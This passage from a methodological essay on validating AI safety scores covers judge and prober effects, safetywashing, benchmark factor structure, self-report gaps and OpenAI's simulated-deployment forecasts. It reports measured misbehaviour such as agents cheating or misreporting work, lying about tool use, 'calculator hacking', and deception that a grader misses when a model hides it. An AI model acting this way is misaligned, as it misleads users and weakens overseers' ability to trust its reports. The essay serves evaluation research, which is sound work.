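That conclusion is too strong, because the nine runs are part of the ten they are compared with. Leaving out one run always moves a ten-run average by one ninth of that run's distance from the average, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. The same ninefold fall would have appeared however erratic the models were. If a single run is typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, the standard error of that average is roughly 3.5 points for one scenario, or about 1.2 points for the average of eight independent scenarios. An error of 1.2 points is small compared with the differences of 5 to 20 points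 that the tool is meant to detect, as long as the claim is about the same eight scenarios.

### Judges, probers and differences between models

Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the judge's effect cancels when the scorer reports differences between models, since a judge who takes ten points off every model leaves the differences unchanged. They support this with their finding that the larger judges mostly disagreed by a single grade and rarely about whether a failure was critical, but they did not measure how much of the effect cancels. In generalizability theory, the variance from judges' overall severity, V(j), cancels, but the variance from judges treating particular models differently, V(mj), does not. Their analysis includes V(mj) in the unexplained variance.

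A stronger prober changes what the tested models do, so the prober's effect does not cancel in the same way. A weak prober applies too little pressure to reveal any failures, while a very strong one pushes even the safe models into failing. With GPT-5 as the prober, the differences between the safe models almost disappeared. A prober that finds failures very well can therefore be useless for ranking models. A scorer who upgrades the prober should retest the old models before comparing them with new ones.

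For these reasons, Gautam and colleagues tie every score to a fixed set of scenarios, grading rules, prober, judge, settings and number of reruns. Changing any of these creates a new instrument. With everything fixed, they consider four kinds of statement justified:

- the order of the tested models
- the categories of scenario in which the models differ most
- differences in the rate of critical failures
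- which judge the scorer used, and in what configuration

They rule out claims that a model is safe in general, that the test covers every hazard, or that a model is certified for use. They also state that meeting the three requirements does not establish construct validity. Experts in the field still have to decide whether the scenarios represent safety in, say, Norwegian public services.

The requirements can at least rule out some measures. Petri, the tool from the realism experiments, grades transcripts on 38 dimensions by default, and Gautam and colleagues tested whether at least one of them would pass. The dimension for concerning behaviour did, with an AUROC above 0.99, but others failed, and only about a third of the 38 were informative for comparing models. A scorer who selects a dimension this way should confirm it on new data, because one of 38 might pass by luck.

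In a larger trial with 36 scenarios, Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis and Gemma 3 at four sizes. Borealis scored higher by 0.8, 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points, from smallest to largest. But in the language category it had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes, so an agency worried about those failures might prefer Gemma. The two largest Borealis models differed by only 1.4 points. Their scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points, which gives that difference a standard error of about 2.1.

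These figures describe reruns of the same 36 scenarios. In the main study, all the results come from one pack of eight, and Gautam and colleagues did not estimate how much the scores would change with another pack. They explain that this would have required many more packs and far more runs than they could manage. In the tracker example, this kind of variation caused nearly all the uncertainty.

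## Testing whether the score measures the named property

A score can stay consistent across repeated tests and still measure something other than the property it is named for. A test called "honesty" might measure general skill, or how well a model pleases the judge. To gather convergent and discriminant evidence, a scorer checks whether the score agrees more with other measures of honesty than with measures of other properties.

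Testing whether a score measures the property it is named for requires results from many models on many tests. Few scorers have these, so most of the evidence comes from large studies of public benchmarks. These studies came out before the two December scores. Two of the studies include OR-Bench, the over-refusal test that Artificial Analysis adapted for its index.

### Separating the property from the method

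Two tests can agree because they measure the same property or because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske therefore described every test as a "trait-method unit" in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). To separate the effect of the property from that of the method, a tester needs to measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and correlate all the results.

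The invented example below uses 50 models and two properties, refusal of harmful requests and candour about flaws in the user's work. In the multiple-choice tests, the model picks the reply it would give, and in the judged tests it writes a reply that a judge model grades. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Candour, multiple choice | Refusal, judged | Candour, judged |
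|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Candour, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Refusal, judged | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Candour, judged | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske read such a table in four steps.

1. Tests of the same property in different formats should correlate clearly above zero. Here they do, at 0.45 for refusal and 0.40 for candour, so there is some convergence.
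2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither property nor format. They are, since the latter are 0.20 and 0.15.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different properties in the same format. They are not. Refusal and candour correlate at 0.60 in multiple choice and 0.55 in the judged tests.
4. The properties should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the format. Checking this takes at least three properties.

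The table also shows roughly how large the method effect is. Multiple-choice refusal scores correlate at 0.60 with multiple-choice candour scores but only 0.15 with judged candour scores. If the tests are about equally reliable, the shared format accounts for most of the difference.

A scorer who had only the multiple-choice tests might conclude from the 0.60 correlation between refusal and candour that both belong to one general trait of safety. Campbell and Fiske found a real case of this in a study of attitudes to authority. In interviews, attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, which seemed to show a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to bosses in the interviews correlated at −0.10 with attitudes to bosses on a checklist.

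Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between measures that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between measures that are as different as possible (validity). Agreement between two language models that grade the same transcripts with the same rubric is near the reliability end. Comparing a model's verdicts with a different kind of measure, such as a record of which files changed, would give better evidence that a cheating rate measures cheating.

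### Unreliable tests hide agreement

Random error in either test lowers the correlation between them, an effect called *attenuation*. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose two properties have a true correlation of 0.8, and the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.42 = 0.52. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from noise, since even two tests of the same property would correlate at only about 0.65 with these reliabilities. A scorer who overlooks this might conclude that the tests measure rather different things.

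Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for the lowering effect of noise, and sometimes shows that noise does not explain a low correlation. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from the 1930s on schoolchildren's honesty, measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The two measures correlated at 0.12. Their reliabilities were 0.80 and 0.38, so the corrected correlation is only about 0.22. The classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy, which are different traits, correlated at 0.74.

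The correction adds no information about the models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.52 has a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.78. Correcting both ends in the example gives 0.16 to 1.21, and a correlation cannot be above 1. Reliabilities estimated by rerunning the same scenarios will be too high for a claim about other scenarios, which makes the correction too small. If one judge grades both tests, its errors may raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

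### Do benchmarks with the same name agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the same patterns in existing safety benchmarks, which nobody had designed to fit together in a matrix. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal, based on what each benchmark's makers said it measured.

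The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored hardly better than the median model. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether models followed the required output format. The instructions for one of these require a single-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 questions have a two-word answer, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

On the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues compared how the benchmarks rank the models, using Spearman's correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones). Capability benchmarks of the same concept consistently agreed, but for the safety concepts of refusal, bias and safety detection, correlations between benchmarks of the same concept varied widely and were often near or below zero. A buyer who picks a model using one bias benchmark might therefore have picked a very different model using another.

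Among the capability benchmarks, those for reasoning agreed with those for knowledge about as well as with one another, so the two names may not stand for separate abilities. Benchmarks for several safety concepts, including ethics, bias and privacy, also correlated more strongly with capability than with one another.

The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias. For example, a model might be told only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report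 when they release a model.

### How much of the agreement comes from the format?

Desai and colleagues also looked for method effects. Model rankings by gender bias and by racial bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings by gender bias on two different benchmarks. Results on a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to results on other multiple-choice tests than to results on refusal tests with free-form answers.

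They then used regression to predict how strongly any two reasoning, comprehension or refusal benchmarks would correlate, based on whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The result depends on how one counts formats.

| How formats are counted | Effect of a shared format | Effect of a shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match, or graded by a model | 0.275 | 0.138 |
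| Graded by a model, or not | 0.526 | −0.058 |

The benchmarks' concepts and formats overlap almost completely, so the second row is weaker evidence than it seems that a benchmark's name makes no difference. Models grade all the refusal benchmarks except one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The regression separates concept from format mostly through the single multiple-choice refusal test and the resemblance between reasoning and comprehension tests. The study gives good reason to suspect a strong method effect, but measuring it would take refusal tests and reasoning tests in every format.

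A scorer could do this on a small scale. Gray Swan, for example, could measure both cheating and an unrelated behaviour, such as asking for clarification, using a judge to grade some scenarios and a program to check others. Desai and colleagues also published their data, so the maker of a new test can run it on some of the same models and see which of the 48 benchmarks its scores resemble.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

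Two tests may also agree because more capable models score higher on both. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then measured how strongly this score correlated with results on various safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

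| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Answers without bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes decisions without discriminating | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Answers without bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
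| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.68. A developer could thus raise a model's ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by making the model bigger, then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

The two BBQ rows help to explain what Desai and colleagues found, because the accuracy figure they used averages the ambiguous questions with those that give enough information to settle the answer. BBQ includes the latter only for comparison, and answering them mainly takes careful reading.

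Tests of moral knowledge correlated with capability much more than tests of conduct did, which is somewhat reassuring for behavioural scores, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. The sycophancy scores also hardly look independent of capability. Their correlation with it was −0.67, so a ranking by resistance to sycophancy comes fairly close to the capability ranking in reverse. The negative sign rules out safetywashing, but capability may still strongly influence the score.

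A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability either. Companies with more money may train larger models and also spend more on safety training. To see whether two safety tests share anything beyond capability, a scorer can calculate a *partial correlation*:

(r₁₂ − r₁c r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability. If two tests correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.75 with capability, the partial correlation is only 0.09, so nearly all of their agreement could come from capability.

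In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared scores on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) in a separate test. After adjusting for knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, although the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97, from 19 models). This is convergent evidence that AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, but it is not evidence about safety in general.

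AgentHarm's ranking of models had little in common with R-Judge's, which is based on how well models read records of agents at work and decide whether anything unsafe happened. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. AgentHarm counts the parts of a harmful task that the agent completes, so the model may have ranked first partly because it lacked the skill to complete them. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested.

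Such comparisons can easily be misleading when they include few models. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless records, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, the correlation was at least 0.5, positive or negative, a quarter of the time. Gray Swan's sample of 20 models is only slightly larger.

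### A model that separates size from ability

Factor analysis is the usual way to find out how many properties lie behind a set of scores. It looks for a few unobserved variables, called *factors*, that would explain the correlations between them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that with language models it tends to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict performance from size, but these laws ignore measurement error.

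Kearns combines factor analysis and scaling laws in a *structured capabilities model*, in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, the structured model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach.

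This is a promising way to quantify construct validity, but Kearns tested it only on capability benchmarks. No comparable law links model size to honesty or cheating, and a scorer would need to know the models' sizes, which most developers of proprietary models keep secret.

A scorer with access to suitable models can run a simpler check by experiment. Gautam and colleagues tested Petri's grading dimensions and found that the score for bizarre behaviour changed with the size of the model but hardly changed when the model's refusals were removed. The score would therefore be a poor measure of safety in this comparison, even though it separates models reliably.

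### Is there one safety or several?

Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because safety concepts may have several dimensions, and what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the standard applied. Two good tests of different aspects of bias could therefore rank models differently. This is a fair point, but the buyer still has the same difficulty, because a score that covers only one dimension of bias needs a narrower name than "bias".

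Desai and colleagues consider refusal and over-refusal tests a successful case of measuring different things. Benchmark makers created over-refusal tests to capture something that refusal tests miss, and models that score well on one do tend to score badly on the other. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict models' answers to single items, using either one trait shared by two benchmarks or a separate trait for each. A larger improvement in prediction from using separate traits suggests that the benchmarks measure different things.

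| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in accuracy (AUROC) from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same concept | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same concept | 0.032 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

The last row has the largest gain of any pair of concepts. But two tests with strongly opposite results may measure a single property from opposite ends, as tests of height and shortness would. The study's shared-trait model can't represent such a relationship, so Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores when comparing them with capability. Unless they also reversed the over-refusal scores, a single dimension running from lenient to strict would also produce a large gain.

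In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models and factor-analysed the results of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three together explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Three refusal benchmarks were at one end of the strictness factor and OR-Bench was at the other. OR-Bench had correlations of about −0.7 with two of the refusal benchmarks. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness.

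The contextual harm factor needs more caution because it may partly reflect the grading method. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching (a program that looks for set phrases in the answer). AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so one would expect it to group with the other refusal tests. Regrading the same answers with a judge model would help to settle whether the grading method affects the factor.

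A single benchmark can measure several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed answers to HarmBench and found that one factor did not explain them. A version with separate factors for standard, contextual and copyright requests fit much better relative to its complexity. These factors were related but not interchangeable, so a model's overall HarmBench score depends on how many requests of each kind the test includes.

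*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), by contrast, tested 37 alignment behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that they form one general factor, which would support a single safety score if it held up. However, all 37 tests belong to one framework, so Campbell and Fiske's reasoning applies here too. Halo in the judge's ratings would produce the same pattern. The finding would be more convincing if the factor also appeared across tests with different formats and judges.

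### When the parts of a score need not agree

Disagreement between the parts of a composite is a problem if each part is meant to be a sign of one underlying property, because the parts should then correlate. Statisticians call this a *reflective* measure. Leaving out one part makes the score less precise but does not change what it means. In a *formative* measure, the parts together define the property. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, including heart rate and breathing. The total is useful even if these signs don't correlate.

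The average of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios could be a measure of a general tendency to cheat, which requires the scenarios to correlate, or a formative score that tallies how often agents cheat over a specified range of tasks, which doesn't. The Safety Index makes more sense as a formative score, because it doesn't need to assume that refusing to help with malware and answering harmless questions have a common cause. Formative scores still need evidence, however. Leaving out a part changes what the score means, and the weights need a justification that correlations cannot supply.

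The weights can decide who comes first. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. With a weight of w on refusals and an ordinary weighted mean, A leads by

(98w + 70(1 − w)) − (90w + 95(1 − w)) = 33w − 25 points.

A therefore comes first only if w is above about 0.76.

| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | Leader |
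|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84.0 | 92.5 | B |
| 0.67 | 88.8 | 91.7 | B |
| 0.76 | 91.3 | 91.2 | A, barely |
| 0.90 | 95.2 | 90.5 | A |

With a weighted harmonic mean, the threshold would be about 0.81, so a reader who knows only that refusals have "the heavier weight" cannot tell which model leads.

At the threshold, one percentage point of refused harmful requests counts as much as about three points of answered harmless requests. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how often people make harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests A would help with two harmful ones and B with ten, but A would also refuse 29,970 harmless requests, compared with 4,995 for B. Choosing A would prevent eight harmful answers and add about 25,000 unnecessary refusals. That could be justified if the harmful answers concern nerve agents, but not if they concern something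 as minor as parking fines. A buyer can do this calculation only if the scorer publishes the component rates as well as the combined score.

A part's weight in the formula may also differ from its influence on the ranking, which depends partly on how much the models differ on that part. Suppose the standard deviation across models is 3 points for refusal rates and 12 points for compliance rates. With weights of two thirds for refusals and one third for compliance, refusals contribute 2 points of variation and compliance contributes 4, so compliance would have more influence on the ranking despite its smaller weight.

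Averaging two negatively correlated scores lowers reliability. If refusal and compliance each have a reliability of 0.9, the same spread and equal weights, but a correlation of −0.7, their average has a reliability of only 0.67, because the differences between models partly cancel and the errors do not. With a correlation of 0.7, the reliability would be 0.94. The differences that remain reflect how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, which is arguably what a buyer wants to know, so the lower reliability is not a reason to drop either part. But the composite may need more test items than its parts do.

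A scorer can deal with most of this by publishing each part, the exact formula, and the range of weights over which the order of the leading models stays the same.

### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to measure a property such as caution or honesty is with a questionnaire, in which the model rates how much it agrees with statements about its own behaviour. Models answer fairly consistently, so the results can look good on the usual statistics.

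Earlier studies had found that language models' self-reports predict their behaviour poorly, but those studies used personality tests written for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis reduced the items to 100, in five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five were highly reliable, with coefficients of at least 0.93.

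Contreras then collected 2,500 answers from the same models to ordinary user requests. Three judge models rated every answer on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
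| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain such a low correlation, because their reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62 would allow correlations of up to 0.55 to 0.78. The result for guardedness is especially informative because people rated that trait most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

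Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction, but the interval for the uncorrected figure includes zero. Models with higher self-reported verbosity also did not clearly write longer answers (0.12). The questionnaire's direct statements and short scenarios about the same behaviours ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07), so the questionnaire would fail the first step of Campbell and Fiske's procedure.

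In the responsiveness row, the questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings of answers from the same models. A scorer who checked it only against judge models would probably have declared it valid. Allowing for length and formatting did not remove the link between self-report and judges, so the two may share some other bias. Contreras therefore advises against validating one automated measure with another and calls for human ratings as well. The evidence for a shared bias is only suggestive, since the difference between the two correlations is just significant (p = 0.04) and the study has 25 models. But the advice is inexpensive to follow, and it also applies to scorers who validate one judge model by its agreement with a second.

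Questionnaire scores can also depend heavily on the conversation around them. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and gave them a standard anxiety test. The models' scores would count as moderate or severe anxiety in a person in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with a therapist using a cognitive style, and none with a neutral therapist. One version of ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 when it saw the questions one at a time and 0 when it saw the whole questionnaire. The anxiety score mostly reflected how the researcher talked to the model. Khadangi and colleagues also found stable themes in what the models said about their training, but they do not claim that the models suffer.

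### Does the property exist?

One objection to all these methods is that correlations can't show that the property exists and that it causes the differences in scores, which are the two conditions set by Borsboom and colleagues. Two anxiety questionnaires could agree perfectly across 50 models because both give higher scores to the same style of writing. They would pass a test of convergence even if no model were anxious.

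In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) applies this objection to language models. A model may agree that it worries about the future, but anxiety in people involves a lasting self and a body that can be harmed. Nobody has established that current models have anything equivalent, and good statistics do not settle whether they do. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regular pattern that researchers mistake for a psychological property when they ignore this question. Lin suggests defining properties that suit models, keeping the role a concept plays in theory without assuming that models have the human version.

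For behavioural scores, the strength of the objection depends on which property the score is named after. There is little doubt that some models are more disposed than others to refuse requests for malware, and this disposition plainly causes the refusals in a test. The existence of a general property of "safety" is much more doubtful, because the factor studies disagree about how many properties there are. A formative composite doesn't meet the two conditions, because it summarises its parts and no single attribute causes them. Such a score can still be useful, but its publisher should present it as a summary.

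The causal condition also calls for experiments, such as checking that an honesty score falls for a copy of a model trained to misreport its work, but not for a copy trained to be better at mathematics. Removing a model's refusals, as Gautam and colleagues did, is an experiment of this kind for refusal scores. Such experiments give stronger evidence than a correlation across 20 models, because the copies share their size, developer and most of their training. However, they cannot show that honesty is a single property. A copy trained to misreport test results might still be frank about a user's bad essay, so a scorer who wants to claim honesty in general would have to check both.

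## Testing whether the score predicts behaviour in real use

A company that buys an agent with a low cheating rate on tests expects less cheating in its own systems. Agreement between tests can't confirm this, because all the tests might differ from real work in the same way. Confirming it requires comparing the score with a criterion from real use, such as the share of customers' coding sessions in which the agent switched off a failing check or misreported its work.

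### How to run a criterion study

A criterion study has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome outside the test that matters to the people who use the score.
2. Write down the predictions and the method of analysis before anyone sees the outcomes, and keep to them. With 20 kinds of misconduct to choose from, a scorer could otherwise report only the one that the score happened to predict best.
3. Measure the outcome independently of the test. Whoever reviews the sessions should not know the scores, and should preferably use a different method from the test's judge.
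4. Compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that each new model will misbehave as often as the one before it. A score that does no better tells a buyer who already knows the old rate nothing new about the outcome.

Concurrent studies, which collect scores and outcomes at about the same time, are quicker than predictive ones, which is useful when models last only months. But a buyer choosing between new models needs a prediction. Concurrent studies can also make a test look more valid than it is, because its makers may have written the scenarios after reading about the incidents that now count as outcomes.

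This is a form of *criterion contamination*, in which the outcome and the prediction partly come from the same information. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference it can make in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They gave 110 people a diagnostic interview about symptoms of depression and a life history interview. The criterion was the number of symptoms recorded in the diagnostic interview. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated with this number at 0.90 when the model read the diagnostic interview and at 0.57 when it read the life history. The two sets of predictions correlated about equally with a separate self-report questionnaire (0.53 and 0.55). Li and colleagues conclude that the 0.90 measures reliability, since it shows how closely the model's predictions match a second reader's ratings of the same material.

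A criterion study can also understate how well a score predicts behaviour. Companies mostly use models that did well in tests, so their logs cover a narrow range of scores. This *restriction of range* lowers the correlation. The nine cheating rates in the earlier table of Gray Swan's results have a standard deviation of about 23 points, compared with about 3 points for the five lowest. If the cheating rate correlated at 0.7 with misconduct in use across all nine models, the correlation among the five lowest would be only about 0.12, assuming the same straight-line relation and the same scatter around it. A scorer therefore also needs outcomes for some models that scored poorly, perhaps from companies that chose them for their price.

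### How little a dozen models can prove

Suppose a scorer has avoided these problems and finds a correlation of 0.6 between test scores and misconduct in use across 12 models. To get an interval, statisticians convert the correlation *r* to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for *n* independent models. Here *z* is 0.693 and the standard error is one third, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.04 to 1.35. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is 0.04 to 0.87.

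If the 12 models come from a few families and count as only six independent ones, the interval widens to −0.41 to 0.95. For the comparison of AgentHarm with jailbreak resistance, Wang and colleagues based their interval on organisations instead of single models and got 0.17 to 0.97. Treating the 19 models as independent would have given a narrower interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.89.

If scores and outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, a scorer needs about 56 independent models to raise the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to 0.4. No scorer has known outcomes for that many models. One way around the shortage is to predict many outcomes for each model instead of one.

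### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI took this approach in the most detailed criterion study of language model behaviour so far. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
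2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the list of categories and the grading instructions, and grade the replies. The share of replies in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data, and the sample excluded business customers, API users and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories included hate, sexual content, made-up facts and deception about tool use.

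The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were still blind to them.

Starting from real conversations also made the test hard to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

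### How good were the forecasts?

When a problem's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse difficult conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, were right in 54%.

The 92% and 54% are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases, pooled over three releases, and only four of those cases belong to the blinded forecast. Three of the usual tests' six misses concern extremism, for which the tests found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulations were right in nine of ten cases and the usual tests in seven. The simulations are probably better, but the percentages make their advantage look more certain than it is.

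The forecast rates correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast can correlate strongly with the real rates. GPT-5.4's real rates, for example, ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. For that model, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

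Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would forecast rates better overall than the previous model's rates did, but a formal comparison did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern would be more useful if forecasters knew in advance which rates would change.

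| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The table shows the method at its best and worst. The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the baseline of repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have missed completely. But it did worse than the baseline on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behaviour by a factor of 21, while the baseline would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

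To find the cause, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the period when it was in use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real technical set-ups rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since corrected what the team suspects was the main difference, but has not yet published new forecasts and outcomes to show how much this helped.

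The simulation also estimated rates better than the usual tests in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected errors in their data after seeing the outcomes. They report the results before and after each correction, and the conclusion about the previous-rate baseline does not depend on the corrections.

### The same grader on both sides

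GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. This is a sensible way to test the simulation, since using different graders would have added errors. But it means the study shows how well OpenAI can predict graded behaviour, which may differ from actual behaviour.

Suppose a model deceives its users in 40 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches a quarter of them. The forecast and the outcome could then both be 10 per 100,000, in perfect agreement. If the next model deceives equally often but hides it better, both figures fall and the agreement looks as good as before.

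The problem is milder than in the depression study, where one interview supplied both the prediction and the outcome. OpenAI's simulated and real replies were different texts, and the team had checked its graders in earlier work. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. Users' complaints would provide a more independent outcome, as would grades from human reviewers who read a sample of the real conversations without seeing the forecasts.

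### Public conversations for scorers without logs

Outside scorers don't have OpenAI's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a set of a million conversations that users agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in ChatGPT.

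The predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too rough for a published rate, but may be enough to tell common problems from rare ones. Within each category, the predicted rankings of the models agreed moderately with the real rankings (average correlation 0.57). In the main study, which covered three of the models, predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

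Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the categories of deceptive or careless conduct from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

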